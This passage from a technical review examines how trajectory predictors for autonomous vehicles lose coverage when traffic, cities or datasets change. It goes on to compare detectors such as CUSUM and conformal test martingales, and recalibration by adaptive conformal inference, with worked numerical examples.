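A newer test, in *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026), also kept the recording method constant, using drone videos of Chinese expressways. An older network's average error over 5 seconds rose from 0.80 metres at the original site to 0.92 metres at a second site in Nanjing, an increase of 14.2%. In another city, Chongqing, the error was 20.8% higher than at the original site. The paper's own model had only 2% to 8% larger errors at the second Nanjing site. However, the test covers a single, unusual manoeuvre.

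### Good rankings with poor coverage

Tests of distribution shift often score a predictor's uncertainty estimates as well as its errors. The Shifts benchmark does this with a *retention curve*.

1. Sort the predictions by their estimated uncertainty.
2. Starting with the most uncertain, replace predictions with the true path, as if a human had taken over.
3. Plot the average error against the fraction of predictions kept.

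A smaller area under the curve is better. The area shrinks if the predictor makes smaller errors or if its uncertainty estimates are highest where its errors are largest.

The curve depends only on the order of the estimates, so it doesn't measure coverage. Suppose a predictor's errors for four cars are 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres, and it draws discs with radii of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4 metres. It ranks the errors perfectly, but every car is outside its disc. Doubling the radii would cover all four cars and leave the curve unchanged. A calibrated disc of the same size for every car can reach 90% coverage without ranking the errors at all.

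Kose, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization*, found that ranking predictions by uncertainty can work better even when errors grow. In one of the Shifts networks they retrained, the average error rose from 1.48 metres in familiar traffic to 1.52 in shifted traffic, while the area under the retention curve fell from 0.42 to 0.36. The correlation between uncertainty and error also rose, from 0.48 to 0.53. An extra training objective that rewards agreement between the two raised these correlations to 0.56 and 0.62. Kose and colleagues call the resulting models "well-calibrated", but they mean that uncertainty rises with error, not that a 90% region contains the true path 90% of the time.

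Their network's error grew by only 3%. In the original benchmark, the same type of network's error grew by 14% or 27%, depending on the cities, but from a lower starting error of about 1.1 metres. A small relative increase can therefore mean that the predictor was already inaccurate on data like its training data.

*Expected calibration error* is closer to a measure of coverage. For each stated probability, from 0 to 100%, the researcher measures how often the true position lies inside the region to which the network assigns that probability. If the network were perfectly calibrated, a plot of measured frequency against stated probability would be a diagonal line. The expected calibration error is the area between the measured curve and that diagonal.

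Each point on the curve gives the coverage at one stated probability, but the area averages the errors across all points and loses their direction. With an expected calibration error of 0.05, the 90% regions could contain anywhere from 58% to 100% of the true positions. In the worst case, the curve follows the diagonal up to 58%, stays flat until the stated probability reaches 90%, and then jumps back to the diagonal. The area of this triangle is 0.32²/2, or about 0.05.

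The measure also describes the network's own probabilities, not sets calibrated on recorded errors. The same is true of a newer test of geographic generalisation in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025).

### From nuScenes to Lyft

Ivanovic, Harrison and Pavone (2022), in *Expanding the Deployment Envelope of Behavior Prediction via Adaptive Meta-Learning*, measured the expected calibration error of a predictor trained on nuScenes and tested on Lyft Level 5, a dataset from Palo Alto, California. The predictor is based on Trajectron++ but treats the weights in the network's last layer as uncertain. It compares each newly observed position with its forecast and corrects the weights. The correction is larger if the weights are uncertain and smaller if the motion is inherently hard to predict.

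Adaptation can happen offline, with a small sample of stored recordings, or online, while the vehicle follows a particular road user. Ivanovic and colleagues report calibration error for the offline case. Without adaptation, the nuScenes predictor was clearly overconfident on Lyft, so its regions contained the true position less often than stated. With adaptation, calibration improved as the predictor received 500 and then 1,000 Lyft samples. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the calibration error unpredictably, but switching to fine-tuning after 100 updates of the last layer made calibration improve faster.

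As observations accumulated online, the predictor assigned higher probability to the true paths. This doesn't show that its prediction regions reached their stated coverage, because sharper predictions can also raise the probability of the true path.

A network trained on Lyft itself was underconfident there, so some miscalibration remained even without a move.

Part of the measured shift comes from differences in the datasets' sampling rates and map formats. Lyft has ten labelled positions a second, compared with two in nuScenes. Ivanovic and colleagues attribute the predictor's initial tendency to overshoot on Lyft to this difference. Lyft's maps also include the lanes through intersections, which nuScenes maps leave out. A company that moved its own vehicles to Palo Alto would normally keep its sampling rate and map format, so it would avoid this part of the shift.

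### Three datasets in one format

In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such differences by converting nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo Open Motion to a common format, with 2 seconds of past motion, 6 seconds to predict and map points half a metre apart. They trained three networks on each dataset and tested them on all three datasets. The table shows the results for MTR, the largest network.

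| Trained on | Training paths | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Each figure is the distance in metres between the true end point and the nearest of six predicted end points, plus a penalty between 0 and 1 if the network assigned a low probability to that predicted path.

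Feng and colleagues mainly compare figures within a column, which shows how much worse a predictor trained elsewhere does than one trained on the local data. Comparisons within a row matter more for coverage, because a developer would size the sets using a predictor's errors on its original dataset and then use the same predictor elsewhere. For MTR, the smallest increase within a row was 46%, from Waymo to nuScenes, and the largest was 158%, from nuScenes to Waymo. Because of the penalty, the 158% increase could correspond to distances that grew by a factor of 2.2 to 4.

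Dataset size explains only part of the gap. When Feng and colleagues trained the smallest network, AutoBot, on 30,000 paths from each dataset, the figure for the nuScenes version still rose from 3.38 on nuScenes to 6.88 on Waymo. With training sets of equal size, the Waymo version had the lowest average error on the other two datasets. Feng and colleagues attribute this to Waymo's more varied driving, including about twice the share of turns.

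Converting datasets to a common format can't remove every artefact. Interpolating a coarse map adds points but no detail, and annotation errors remain. Each dataset's creators also chose which vehicles to use as prediction cases. The easiest cases, where a simple extrapolation of past motion comes close to the true end point, make up about 24% of the cases in Waymo, 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2. Some of this difference may come from the choice of cases rather than from how traffic behaves.

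As a control, Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on one city at a time within a single dataset, nuPlan.

| Trained in | Pittsburgh | Boston | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The error measure grew by 13% for predictors trained in Pittsburgh and tested in Boston, and by 133% for those trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and tested in Pittsburgh. A change of city therefore increases errors even within the same dataset, although training on only 10,000 samples per city may exaggerate the effect. Long and colleagues found that a constant-velocity predictor had nearly equal errors in Boston and Singapore, but the error of an AutoBot version trained in Boston rose from 2.2 there to 3.4 in Singapore.

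Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, studied all 552 ordered pairs of 24 datasets. They trained a network to summarise each traffic scene as a list of 32 numbers, then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the summaries of each pair of datasets. Predictors transferred better between datasets with a smaller divergence. The divergence could help a developer choose training data, but it can't serve as a shift budget for prediction sets because it compares approximate summaries of scenes, not the distributions of scores.

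A larger collection of datasets also does not by itself separate differences in traffic from differences in recording method. Drones recorded all eight datasets with German traffic, while instrumented vehicles recorded most of the US ones. Moving a predictor from US vehicle data to German data therefore changes both the country and the sensor. Westny and colleagues resample all tracks to ten positions a second and compare predictions over 3 seconds, but the difference in viewpoint remains. In their plot of the scene summaries, the drone dataset INTERACTION appears close to Waymo's vehicle recordings, so this difference does not always dominate.

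### Unseen locations in INTERACTION

The INTERACTION dataset contains recordings from 18 locations in several countries. Lu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Motion Prediction with Variational Bayesian Mixture*, used it to test whether a predictor becomes less certain in places it has not seen. Of the 22,498 test cases, 7,898 came from unseen locations. They compared their model with an ensemble of simpler networks and measured uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when the predicted probability is more spread out.

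| Model | Type of road | Entropy, familiar places | Entropy, unseen places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Merge | 422.6 | 429.3 |
| Lu and colleagues | Roundabout | 428.1 | 431.2 |
| Lu and colleagues | Intersection | 429.6 | 427.1 |
| Ensemble | Merge | 91.0 | 87.7 |
| Ensemble | Roundabout | 95.6 | 104.6 |
| Ensemble | Intersection | 92.7 | 76.4 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that their model can distinguish unfamiliar data, citing entropy increases of 1.5% for merges and 0.6% for roundabouts. Percentages are a poor way to compare entropies of positions, because switching from metres to centimetres adds a constant to every value and so changes the percentages. The absolute differences give only weak support for the conclusion. The increase for merges is larger than the spread reported within each group, but the increase for roundabouts is smaller, and the model's uncertainty fell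 slightly at unseen intersections. The ensemble's uncertainty fell at both unseen merges and unseen intersections.

If a developer scaled prediction sets by such estimates, the sets could shrink at an unfamiliar intersection. Coverage could then fall, depending on the errors there, but Lu and colleagues do not report errors separately for seen and unseen locations. Their model's final error was 0.446 metres on the whole test set and 0.431 metres on the validation set. The error could therefore have risen greatly at the unseen locations only if the familiar test cases were easier than the validation cases.

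### More varied training data

MTR had lower errors on nuScenes and Argoverse 2 when trained on all three datasets than when trained on either alone, and its error on Waymo was no higher. *DeepUrban* (2026) reports a similar benefit from adding aerial recordings of a Munich street to nuScenes, with errors up to 44% lower. In both cases the training set also grew, so variety may not be the only cause.

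In *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, Jaiswal (2026) trained one model on 63,000 nuPlan scenarios and another on the same number drawn at random from nuPlan and Argoverse 2 combined. On held-out Argoverse 2 scenarios, the model trained on both datasets had a 16.5% lower "surprise score", which measures how badly a network predicts its own internal representation of the next moments.

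The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of geographic diversity. The combined pool has about 200,000 scenarios from Argoverse 2 and 63,000 from nuPlan, so roughly three-quarters of it came from the same dataset as the test. Unlike the nuPlan model, the combined model was trained on streets, sensors and labels similar to those in the test. A model trained on 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenarios alone did worse than the combined one, which would support the diversity explanation, but Jaiswal ran it only once and its training became unstable.

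The surprise score is also hard to compare between models. It is calculated from errors in each network's own internal representation, so a network whose representations vary less can get a lower score without predicting traffic better. The study therefore provides little evidence about errors in metres, and none about coverage.

### What error growth implies for coverage

The results in metres allow a rough estimate of the coverage that sets calibrated at 90% would still have after a shift. On Shifts, the error of the nearest end point is the same as the nearest-mode score that a developer could use to size a union of discs. If every error grows by the same factor, the earlier formulas for Rayleigh and exponential errors give the new coverage.

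| Move | Growth in average error | Coverage, Rayleigh errors | Coverage, exponential errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow to Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin | 15–23% | 78–83% | 85–87% |
| Moscow to Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor | 31–40% | 69–74% | 81–83% |
| Nanjing to Chongqing, lane changes | 21% | 79% | 85% |
| Boston to Singapore, AutoBot | 55% | 62% | 77% |

The last row gives AutoBot's score as a distance, although the score includes the probability penalty. The Chongqing row uses an error averaged over the 5 seconds.

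The assumption that all errors grow equally matters more than the choice between the two curves. Without it, if the average error rises by 40%, the coverage of a 90% set calibrated on Rayleigh errors could be anywhere from about 18% to 100%. The average error alone therefore can't show whether a 90% set still works.

The researchers could measure coverage directly without new recordings. They already have an error for every case, so they would only need to calibrate a threshold on held-out cases from the familiar place and count how many errors in the new place exceed it.

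## Tests of methods that detect a change in traffic

Developers can measure the loss of coverage in a new place if they have recordings from it. A vehicle that has just arrived has none, so researchers have built detectors that raise an alarm while it drives. Some detectors score how unfamiliar each scene is. Others track prediction errors over time or test the exchangeability assumption behind the coverage guarantee.

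### Scoring one scene at a time

A single-scene detector scores each scene and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually judge such detectors by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of shifted scenes that the detector flags against the share of familiar scenes that it flags by mistake. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen shifted scene scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

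In *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) used a predictor that compresses each road user's past motion and surroundings into 128 numbers. They fitted a mixture of six normal distributions to these numbers, using only training scenes from Moscow in dry weather. A scene gets a high score if the mixture assigns it a low probability density. On the Shifts test set, the AUROC was 56.8%, or 59.3% with a version of the predictor whose predicted spread was fixed. The uncertainty estimates of earlier predictors had reached 51% to 54%.

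They also trained a second network to estimate the size of the prediction error. It ranked errors well, with an area under the retention curve of 0.232, where a perfect ranking would give 0.190 and a random one 0.536. But its AUROC as a detector of shifted scenes was only 52.3%. The mixture had a better AUROC but a poor retention area of 0.440. An unfamiliar scene is therefore not necessarily hard to predict. The predictor's average error was only 20% larger in the shifted traffic, so many of those scenes must have been as easy as familiar ones. A detector that gives these easy scenes low scores still gets a lower AUROC.

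*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) raised the AUROC on Shifts to 71.0%. Its method makes the network forecast something the vehicle has already seen, because the vehicle can't check a forecast of the future until later.

1. Split the recorded past motion into two halves.
2. Keep the predictor's encoder, the part that summarises the scene, unchanged. Train a new decoder to forecast the second half from the first.
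3. In a new scene, compute the *loss*, which measures how badly this forecast fits the second half.
4. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs of the decoder's last layer. The length of the gradient is the score.

The gradient measures how steeply the loss changes with those inputs. Using the gradient as the score matters because the loss itself had an AUROC of only 51.0%. One possible reason is that the decoder also predicts its own uncertainty. For a normal distribution with spread σ and an error *e*, the loss is ln σ + *e*²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and its slope with respect to the predicted position is *e*/σ². An error of 1 metre with σ = 1 and an error of 0.77 metres with σ = 0.5 give almost the same loss, but the slope is about three times as large in the second case.

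De Vita and colleagues also removed one kind of driving at a time from the training data of the first Argoverse dataset and tested whether the detector recognised it. This table compares its AUROC with the best of three standard detectors.

| Removed from training | Gradient score | Best standard detector |
|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 71.3% | 61.0% |
| Left turns | 70.3% | 55.2% |
| Vehicles above the median top speed | 79.2% | 70.8% |

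The Argoverse results are less reliable than they appear in the table. De Vita and colleagues report that the results varied noticeably between repeated runs and that unfamiliar cases often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the reverse of the pattern on Shifts. They suspect that training converged poorly after they had removed so much data. When the pattern reverses, the AUROC is above 50% only if low scores are treated as the warning sign, and a developer without examples of the shift wouldn't know to do that.

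Even an AUROC of 71% is too low for alarms about individual scenes. If the scores of familiar and shifted scenes followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flags 5% of familiar scenes would flag only about 19% of shifted ones, or 8% at an AUROC of 56.8%. But a new city or a snowy week affects many scenes in a row. Under the same assumption, the 71% detector would detect the shift about 99% of the time, with 5% false alarms, if its score were averaged over 25 independent scenes. Averaging doesn't help with an erratic driver who may appear in only one scene.

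### Following a stream of errors

*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, gathers evidence over time without requiring a fixed number of scenes. Let *f* be the probability density of prediction errors in familiar traffic and *g* the density after the change. Each new error *e* contributes ln(*g*(*e*)/*f*(*e*)), which is positive if the error is more typical of the new traffic. If the change happened at case *k*, the evidence for it is the sum of all contributions since then. Because *k* is unknown, CUSUM uses the starting point that gives the largest sum. The largest sum either continues from the previous case or starts afresh at zero, so the vehicle needs to store only one number:

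*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + ln(*g*(*e*ₜ)/*f*(*e*ₜ)))

It raises an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold *b*.

In the running example, errors follow a Rayleigh distribution and a disc of 2.4 metres covers 90% of them. If the test is meant to detect a doubling of all errors, each contribution is 0.3*e*² − 1.39, so errors above about 2.15 metres raise *W* and smaller ones lower it. In the short run below, errors double from the fourth case onwards and *b* is 5.

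| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (m) | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Contribution | −1.0 | +0.5 | −1.1 | +1.3 | −0.2 | +2.3 | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| *W* | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.9 |

The large error in case 2 has no lasting effect because the next error is small. The alarm comes at case 8, the fifth case after the change.

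Before the change, the average contribution is negative, so *W* keeps falling back to zero. Afterwards the average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *g* from *f*, which is positive, so *W* climbs. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but takes longer to reach. For independent errors, setting *b* = ln *N* keeps the average time between false alarms at *N* cases or more, and the delay is then roughly *b* divided by the divergence. No other rule with the same limit on false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay. For *N* = 10,000 and Rayleigh errors, the formula gives these delays if the developer knows how much the errors will grow.

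| Errors multiplied by | Coverage of a 90% set | Approximate delay, in cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 85% | 475 |
| 1.2 | 80% | 122 |
| 1.5 | 64% | 21 |
| 2 | 44% | 6 |

A vehicle can thus detect a collapse in coverage almost at once, but it needs hundreds of independent cases to detect a loss of five percentage points. Making false alarms 100 times rarer would lengthen each delay by only half, because the threshold grows with the logarithm of *N*. That may be worthwhile, since a vehicle making ten forecasts a second for one road user goes through 10,000 cases in only 17 minutes.

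Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested CUSUM on three driving datasets: nuScenes, ApolloScape and NGSIM, a set of US motorway recordings. They created the change by slightly moving one position in a vehicle's recorded past so that the predictor would make larger errors. In one run they introduced the change at step 490, and CUSUM, with a threshold of 7, raised an alarm at step 504.

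The researchers then compared average detection delays on ApolloScape, with every method set to the same average time between false alarms. CUSUM took 3 samples to detect the change when it had full models of the errors before and after it. It took 5 when it had only the mean and variance of the later errors, and 8 when it had only the mean and variance of both. Two simpler statistical tests took 15 and 50 samples.

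These delays are probably shorter than a vehicle would achieve after moving to a new city. The altered positions increased average errors by 35% to 165%, depending on the dataset and predictor, while errors on Shifts grew by 15% to 40%. The fastest version also used a model of the altered errors, which no developer has before a shift happens. Guo and colleagues propose instead using the error distribution from before the shift, moved up by the smallest increase worth detecting. They prove that if false alarms must be very rare, this choice nearly minimises the longest delay over all increases of at least that size. A version designed for a much larger increase would detect that increase sooner but can miss smaller ones. When errors rose by 2.5, a version designed for an increase of 1 detected the change, but those designed for 5 and 10 did not.

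In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) found that prediction errors also vary in familiar traffic, falling into a low-error mode and a high-error mode. The high-error mode contained 6% to 42% of cases, depending on the dataset and predictor. Their detector assigns each new error to the more probable mode, compares it with typical errors in that mode, and keeps a separate sum and threshold for each mode. Its AUROC was 0.93 with one predictor and 0.95 with the other, compared with 0.87 and 0.89 for ordinary CUSUM.

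The benefit depends on how long each mode lasts. In simulated sequences with persistent modes and random switches between them, the average delay fell from 18.7 to 11.2 steps. When the mode never changed, the delay fell only from 12.3 to 11.8 steps. In another test, the delay was 8.2 steps with full knowledge of the new errors and 12.4 with none, at a false-alarm rate of about 0.035. Under Guo and Su's definition, that rate means a false alarm about every 29 steps, which would be far too often on the road.

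Their detector accepts any sequence of the two modes as normal, so it may miss a change in how often each mode occurs. If the low-error mode were mostly straight driving and the high-error mode mostly turns, each error would still be typical of its mode after the share of turning cars rose from 20% to 50%. In the running example, that rise lowers coverage from 90% to 82.5%. A single model of all errors could detect the change but would give more false alarms in ordinary traffic.

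### Betting against exchangeability

A *conformal test martingale* tests exchangeability directly, so unlike CUSUM, it requires neither a model of familiar errors nor a guess at the new ones. It first gives each new case a *p-value*, the fraction of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new score. A random number breaks ties. A p-value of 0.02 means that the new score is among the largest 2%. If the cases are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

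The test then bets against that even spread. The player starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each case by

1 + ε(*p* − 0.5)

where ε is −1 to bet on small p-values, 1 to bet on large ones and 0 to sit out. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the capital by 1.45, and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. If p-values are evenly spread, the average factor is exactly 1 and the game is fair. Four p-values of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.02 would raise the capital to 1.45 × 1.40 × 1.20 × 1.48, or about 3.6.

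A large capital is evidence of a shift because a player is unlikely to get rich in a fair game. Suppose a player starts with 1 and stops on reaching 100. The average final capital can't exceed 1, so at most one player in 100 can ever reach 100. This result, *Ville's inequality*, holds however long the game lasts. If a vehicle raises an alarm when its capital reaches 100, it therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, as long as its cases remain exchangeable.

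*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) divides the capital between the three bets and reallocates 1% of it evenly at each step, so the player doesn't have to know in advance which bet will make money. The player tends to lose money while nothing changes, which makes a later shift slower to detect. The paper therefore also gives versions that compare the present capital with its earlier values, as CUSUM does. These versions limit how often false alarms occur instead of the chance that one ever occurs.

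The test is slower than CUSUM because it assumes less. If Rayleigh errors double, the bet on small p-values multiplies the capital by about 1.26 per case, so the capital takes about 20 cases to grow by a factor of 100. CUSUM with the correct model would multiply its likelihood ratio by 100 in about three cases. The estimate of 20 cases assumes that the player places the whole capital on the right bet and that old cases dominate the p-values. As new cases join the comparison, they start to look normal and the capital grows more slowly.

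The choice of score strongly affects the delay in detecting a change. Vovk and colleagues calibrated predictors of wine quality on white wines and then switched to red. With a neural network, the median delay was 55 wines if the score kept the sign of the error and 88 if it used only the size. With another predictor, the delays were 156 and 720. A disc around a predicted position uses only the size of the error, so a developer who monitors the same score may miss a consistent bias. Monitoring signed errors along and across the road separately could reveal sooner that, for example, a predictor overshoots in a new city.

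The shortest median delay, 29 wines, came from a score that measured only how far a wine's chemical properties were from those in the training data, without using its quality. But such a detector doesn't show whether predictions have become worse. Vovk and colleagues point out that scores based on errors do not react to a covariate shift that the predictor handles well. They regard this as correct, since there is then no reason to retrain.

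### Ignoring shifts that weights can correct

Error-based scores can still cause unnecessary alarms, because a fall in errors also breaks exchangeability. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) address this in *WATCH* by combining the betting test with weighted conformal prediction and running two tests side by side.

1. One test uses only the inputs and detects changes in which situations occur.
2. When this test raises an alarm, a classifier starts learning to distinguish old inputs from new ones, which gives a weight for each calibration case.
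3. The main test uses prediction errors. From then on, it computes its p-values with these weights, so a correctly weighted covariate shift leaves them evenly spread.
4. If the main test still raises an alarm, the weights have not corrected the shift. If only the main test raises an alarm, the method attributes it to a change in how outcomes depend on inputs.

In an experiment on medical spending data, a covariate shift after 500 cases made the outcomes easier to predict. The ordinary test raised an alarm even though coverage of the ordinary 90% sets rose. The weighted test raised no alarm, and the weighted sets became narrower while keeping 90% coverage. With photographs, the weighted test raised an alarm at a severe change in brightness but not at a slight one.

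Prinster and colleagues measured how quickly a weighted betting test detects shifts in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Its average delay was 116 to 190 cases on three datasets, while a test that tracks the miss rate directly took 537 to 803 cases. Both tests had a 1% limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. When only the average frequency of false alarms was limited, the two tests were nearly equally fast on two of the datasets, with delays of 102 and 156 cases for the weighted test and 111 and 154 for the miss-rate test. The ordinary betting test was about as fast as the weighted one, so the weights help to prevent unnecessary alarms but don't speed up detection.

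The researchers corrected an error in the original theory in a later version. To guarantee independent p-values, they had to add the assumption that a new case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. They report that the correction doesn't affect their experiments.

None of these tests used traffic data. In driving, the classifier could recognise a new city from its map, the problem described earlier for weighted prediction sets. The diagnosis also depends on the inputs. If they omit the weather, for example, the method will misclassify the effects of rain as changed behaviour.

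### When a drastic change leaves no trace

Exchangeable data give evenly spread p-values, but so can data that are not exchangeable. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, constructs a large shift that no conformal test martingale can detect. The input *X* and outcome *Y* are normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. For a given *x*, the outcome has a mean of 0.5*x* and a variance of 0.75. The score is the density of *y* given *x*, which is ideal for making small prediction sets.

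Suppose the means of *X* and *Y* move from (0, 0) to (20, 10). The old and new data do not overlap, but the move is along the line *y* = 0.5*x*, so the distribution of *Y* for a given *x* stays the same, and so does the distribution of scores. In a simulation with 10,000 cases on each side of the change, the p-values stayed evenly spread and the player's capital kept shrinking. A much smaller move to (2, 2), which is off the line, raised the capital above 10²⁵⁵.

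The test detects only the shift that reduces coverage. After the move to (2, 2), the outcome is on average 1 higher than predicted, and a 90% interval calibrated before the change covers only about 69% of cases. After the move to (20, 10), which the test does not detect, the interval still covers 90%. If *X* were a car's speed and *Y* the distance it travels, this second shift would mean that all cars go much faster but still travel the distance predicted for their speed.

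However, the p-values reflect only average coverage. Suppose coverage rises from 95% to 97.5% for the 80% of cars going straight and falls from 70% to 60% for the 20% that turn. The average stays at 90%. If the remaining scores also balance out, the p-values stay evenly spread while two in five turning cars leave their regions. A separate test for turns would reveal this, but each additional test needs a stricter threshold to limit the total number of false alarms. Hallberg Szabadváry also suggests adding a score that measures how far a case lies from the centre of the old data. That would detect the shift to (20, 10), but it would also cause alarms about changes that don't affect coverage.

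### Overlapping forecasts and models that adapt

Betting tests can also raise alarms when traffic has not changed. A vehicle that makes a new 6-second forecast ten times a second scores heavily overlapping stretches of driving. As with the overlapping windows in calibration data, one unexpected turn produces a run of large errors, and the player wins a bet on each error even though they all come from the same turn.

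Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured this effect in general time-series forecasting. They simulated data with no change and made 96-step forecasts at every step. When errors were independent between forecasts, the capital reached the alarm threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs, in line with their 5% limit. When consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 target values, it reached the threshold in 58 or 59 of 60 runs. Using only forecasts made 96 steps apart restored the guarantee for a correctly specified model.

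That spacing would give the vehicle one score every 6 seconds for each road user. Twenty cases from one road user would then take two minutes, and most road users would be out of sight by then. The vehicle can follow several at once, but the errors for road users in the same scene are related. CUSUM's false-alarm limit assumes independent errors, so overlapping forecasts undermine it too.

Changes are also harder to detect reliably when the predictor updates itself while driving. Han and colleagues ran a betting test on the errors of a model that was correcting its own forecasts. In a simulation with no change, the test raised false alarms in all 60 runs for versions that were still learning their noise level, because the learning itself made the scores drift. With a fixed noise level, it raised them in 1 to 3 runs. When a lasting change did occur, the model absorbed it within one forecast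 horizon and its errors returned to normal, which hid the change from the test. The errors of a frozen copy of the model stayed high, so a developer can get a clearer signal by monitoring such a copy.

Monitoring errors also requires waiting for the true path. The error of a 6-second forecast is known only after 6 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 83 metres in that time. In the ApolloScape test by Guo and colleagues, the predictors looked six steps ahead, so a detection delay of three samples would become about nine steps on the road. Checking the first half-second of each forecast would give faster feedback, but a driver who is about to turn may still be on the predicted path then. Single-scene detectors such as the gradient score avoid the wait because they use only past motion.

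### What a vehicle can do after an alarm

Detecting a change in traffic is only useful if the vehicle has a safer way to drive. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) presents SODA-MPC, which switches between two controllers. The normal controller relies on the average forecast of ten small neural networks. The other does not use the forecasts and avoids everywhere a pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed.

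The switch depends on how much the ten networks' predictions differ, measured by their largest spread in any direction. The researchers set the threshold by split conformal prediction on real pedestrian paths, with a target of about 4% false alarms. Because this calibration uses only normal behaviour, it does not guarantee that the vehicle will detect any given share of dangerous cases. The networks may also all produce similar wrong forecasts. In the INTERACTION test by Lu and colleagues, for example, an ensemble's estimated uncertainty fell at unfamiliar intersections.

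Contreras and colleagues ran 20 simulations of each controller at a pedestrian crossing. The pedestrian followed a recorded path in the normal case. In the hostile case, the pedestrian behaved normally for 1.3 seconds, then ran at the car at full speed to force a collision. SODA-MPC had no collisions and got past the pedestrian in 60% of normal runs. Using the networks alone raised the normal success rate to 70%, but the car hit the hostile pedestrian. The conformal planner by Lindemann and colleagues matched SODA-MPC's 60% but also collided in the hostile case, because its safety margin came from normal pedestrians. The worst-case controller on its own was safe but never reached its destination.

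SODA-MPC had no collisions in its twenty runs, but even if all of them had involved the hostile pedestrian, twenty runs would be too few to rule out a true collision rate of up to about 14%. Running straight at the car is also an unusually obvious change in behaviour.

The detector flagged 91.3% of hostile behaviour and 4.4% of normal behaviour. With the larger predictor Trajectron++ on nuScenes, it flagged 211 of 230 hostile paths (91.7%) and 869 of 6,230 normal ones (13.9%). The false-alarm rate was higher because one flagged moment was enough to flag a whole path. If one pedestrian in 1,000 were hostile, these rates would give about 150 false alarms for every correct one. If ten normal pedestrians were in view and errors were independent, the detector would flag at least one of them 78% of the time. The car would spend much of its time under a controller under which it rarely gets through,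 and Contreras and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too cautious in dense traffic.

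## Tests of methods that recalibrate while driving

With adaptive conformal inference (ACI), a vehicle adjusts its prediction sets after every outcome, so it can respond to new traffic without waiting for an alarm. Gibbs and Candès introduced the method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Unlike a fixed shift budget, ACI needs no advance limit on how much traffic can change, and its guarantee holds for any sequence of errors. But the guarantee applies only to average coverage over a long drive, and it weakens when outcomes arrive late.

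### The update and its proof

ACI keeps a *working level* αₜ, the miss rate that the vehicle aims for at update *t*. The threshold for the next set is the 1 − αₜ quantile of the stored scores, so a lower level gives a larger set. After each outcome, the level changes to

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where α is the permitted miss rate, errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ is a step size that the developer chooses. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Nine hits therefore make up for one miss.

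The proof of the long-run guarantee has four steps.

1. If the level falls below 0, the prediction set becomes the whole plane. It can't miss, so the next update raises the level. If the level rises above 1, the set is empty and certain to miss, so the next update lowers it.
2. A single update changes the level by less than γ, so the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
3. Over *T* updates, the level changes in total by γ × (α*T* − number of misses).
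4. Dividing by γ*T* shows that the gap between the observed miss rate and α equals the total change in the level divided by γ*T*. By step 2, that change is at most max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ.

The miss rate therefore differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ*T*)

If the level starts at 0.1 and γ is 0.05, the bound is 19/*T*. After 1,000 updates, it is 0.019, so the miss rate must be between 8.1% and 11.9%. After 50 updates, it is 0.38, so the miss rate could be as high as 48%. At ten updates a second, 50 updates take five seconds, about as long as a pedestrian takes to cross a narrow street.

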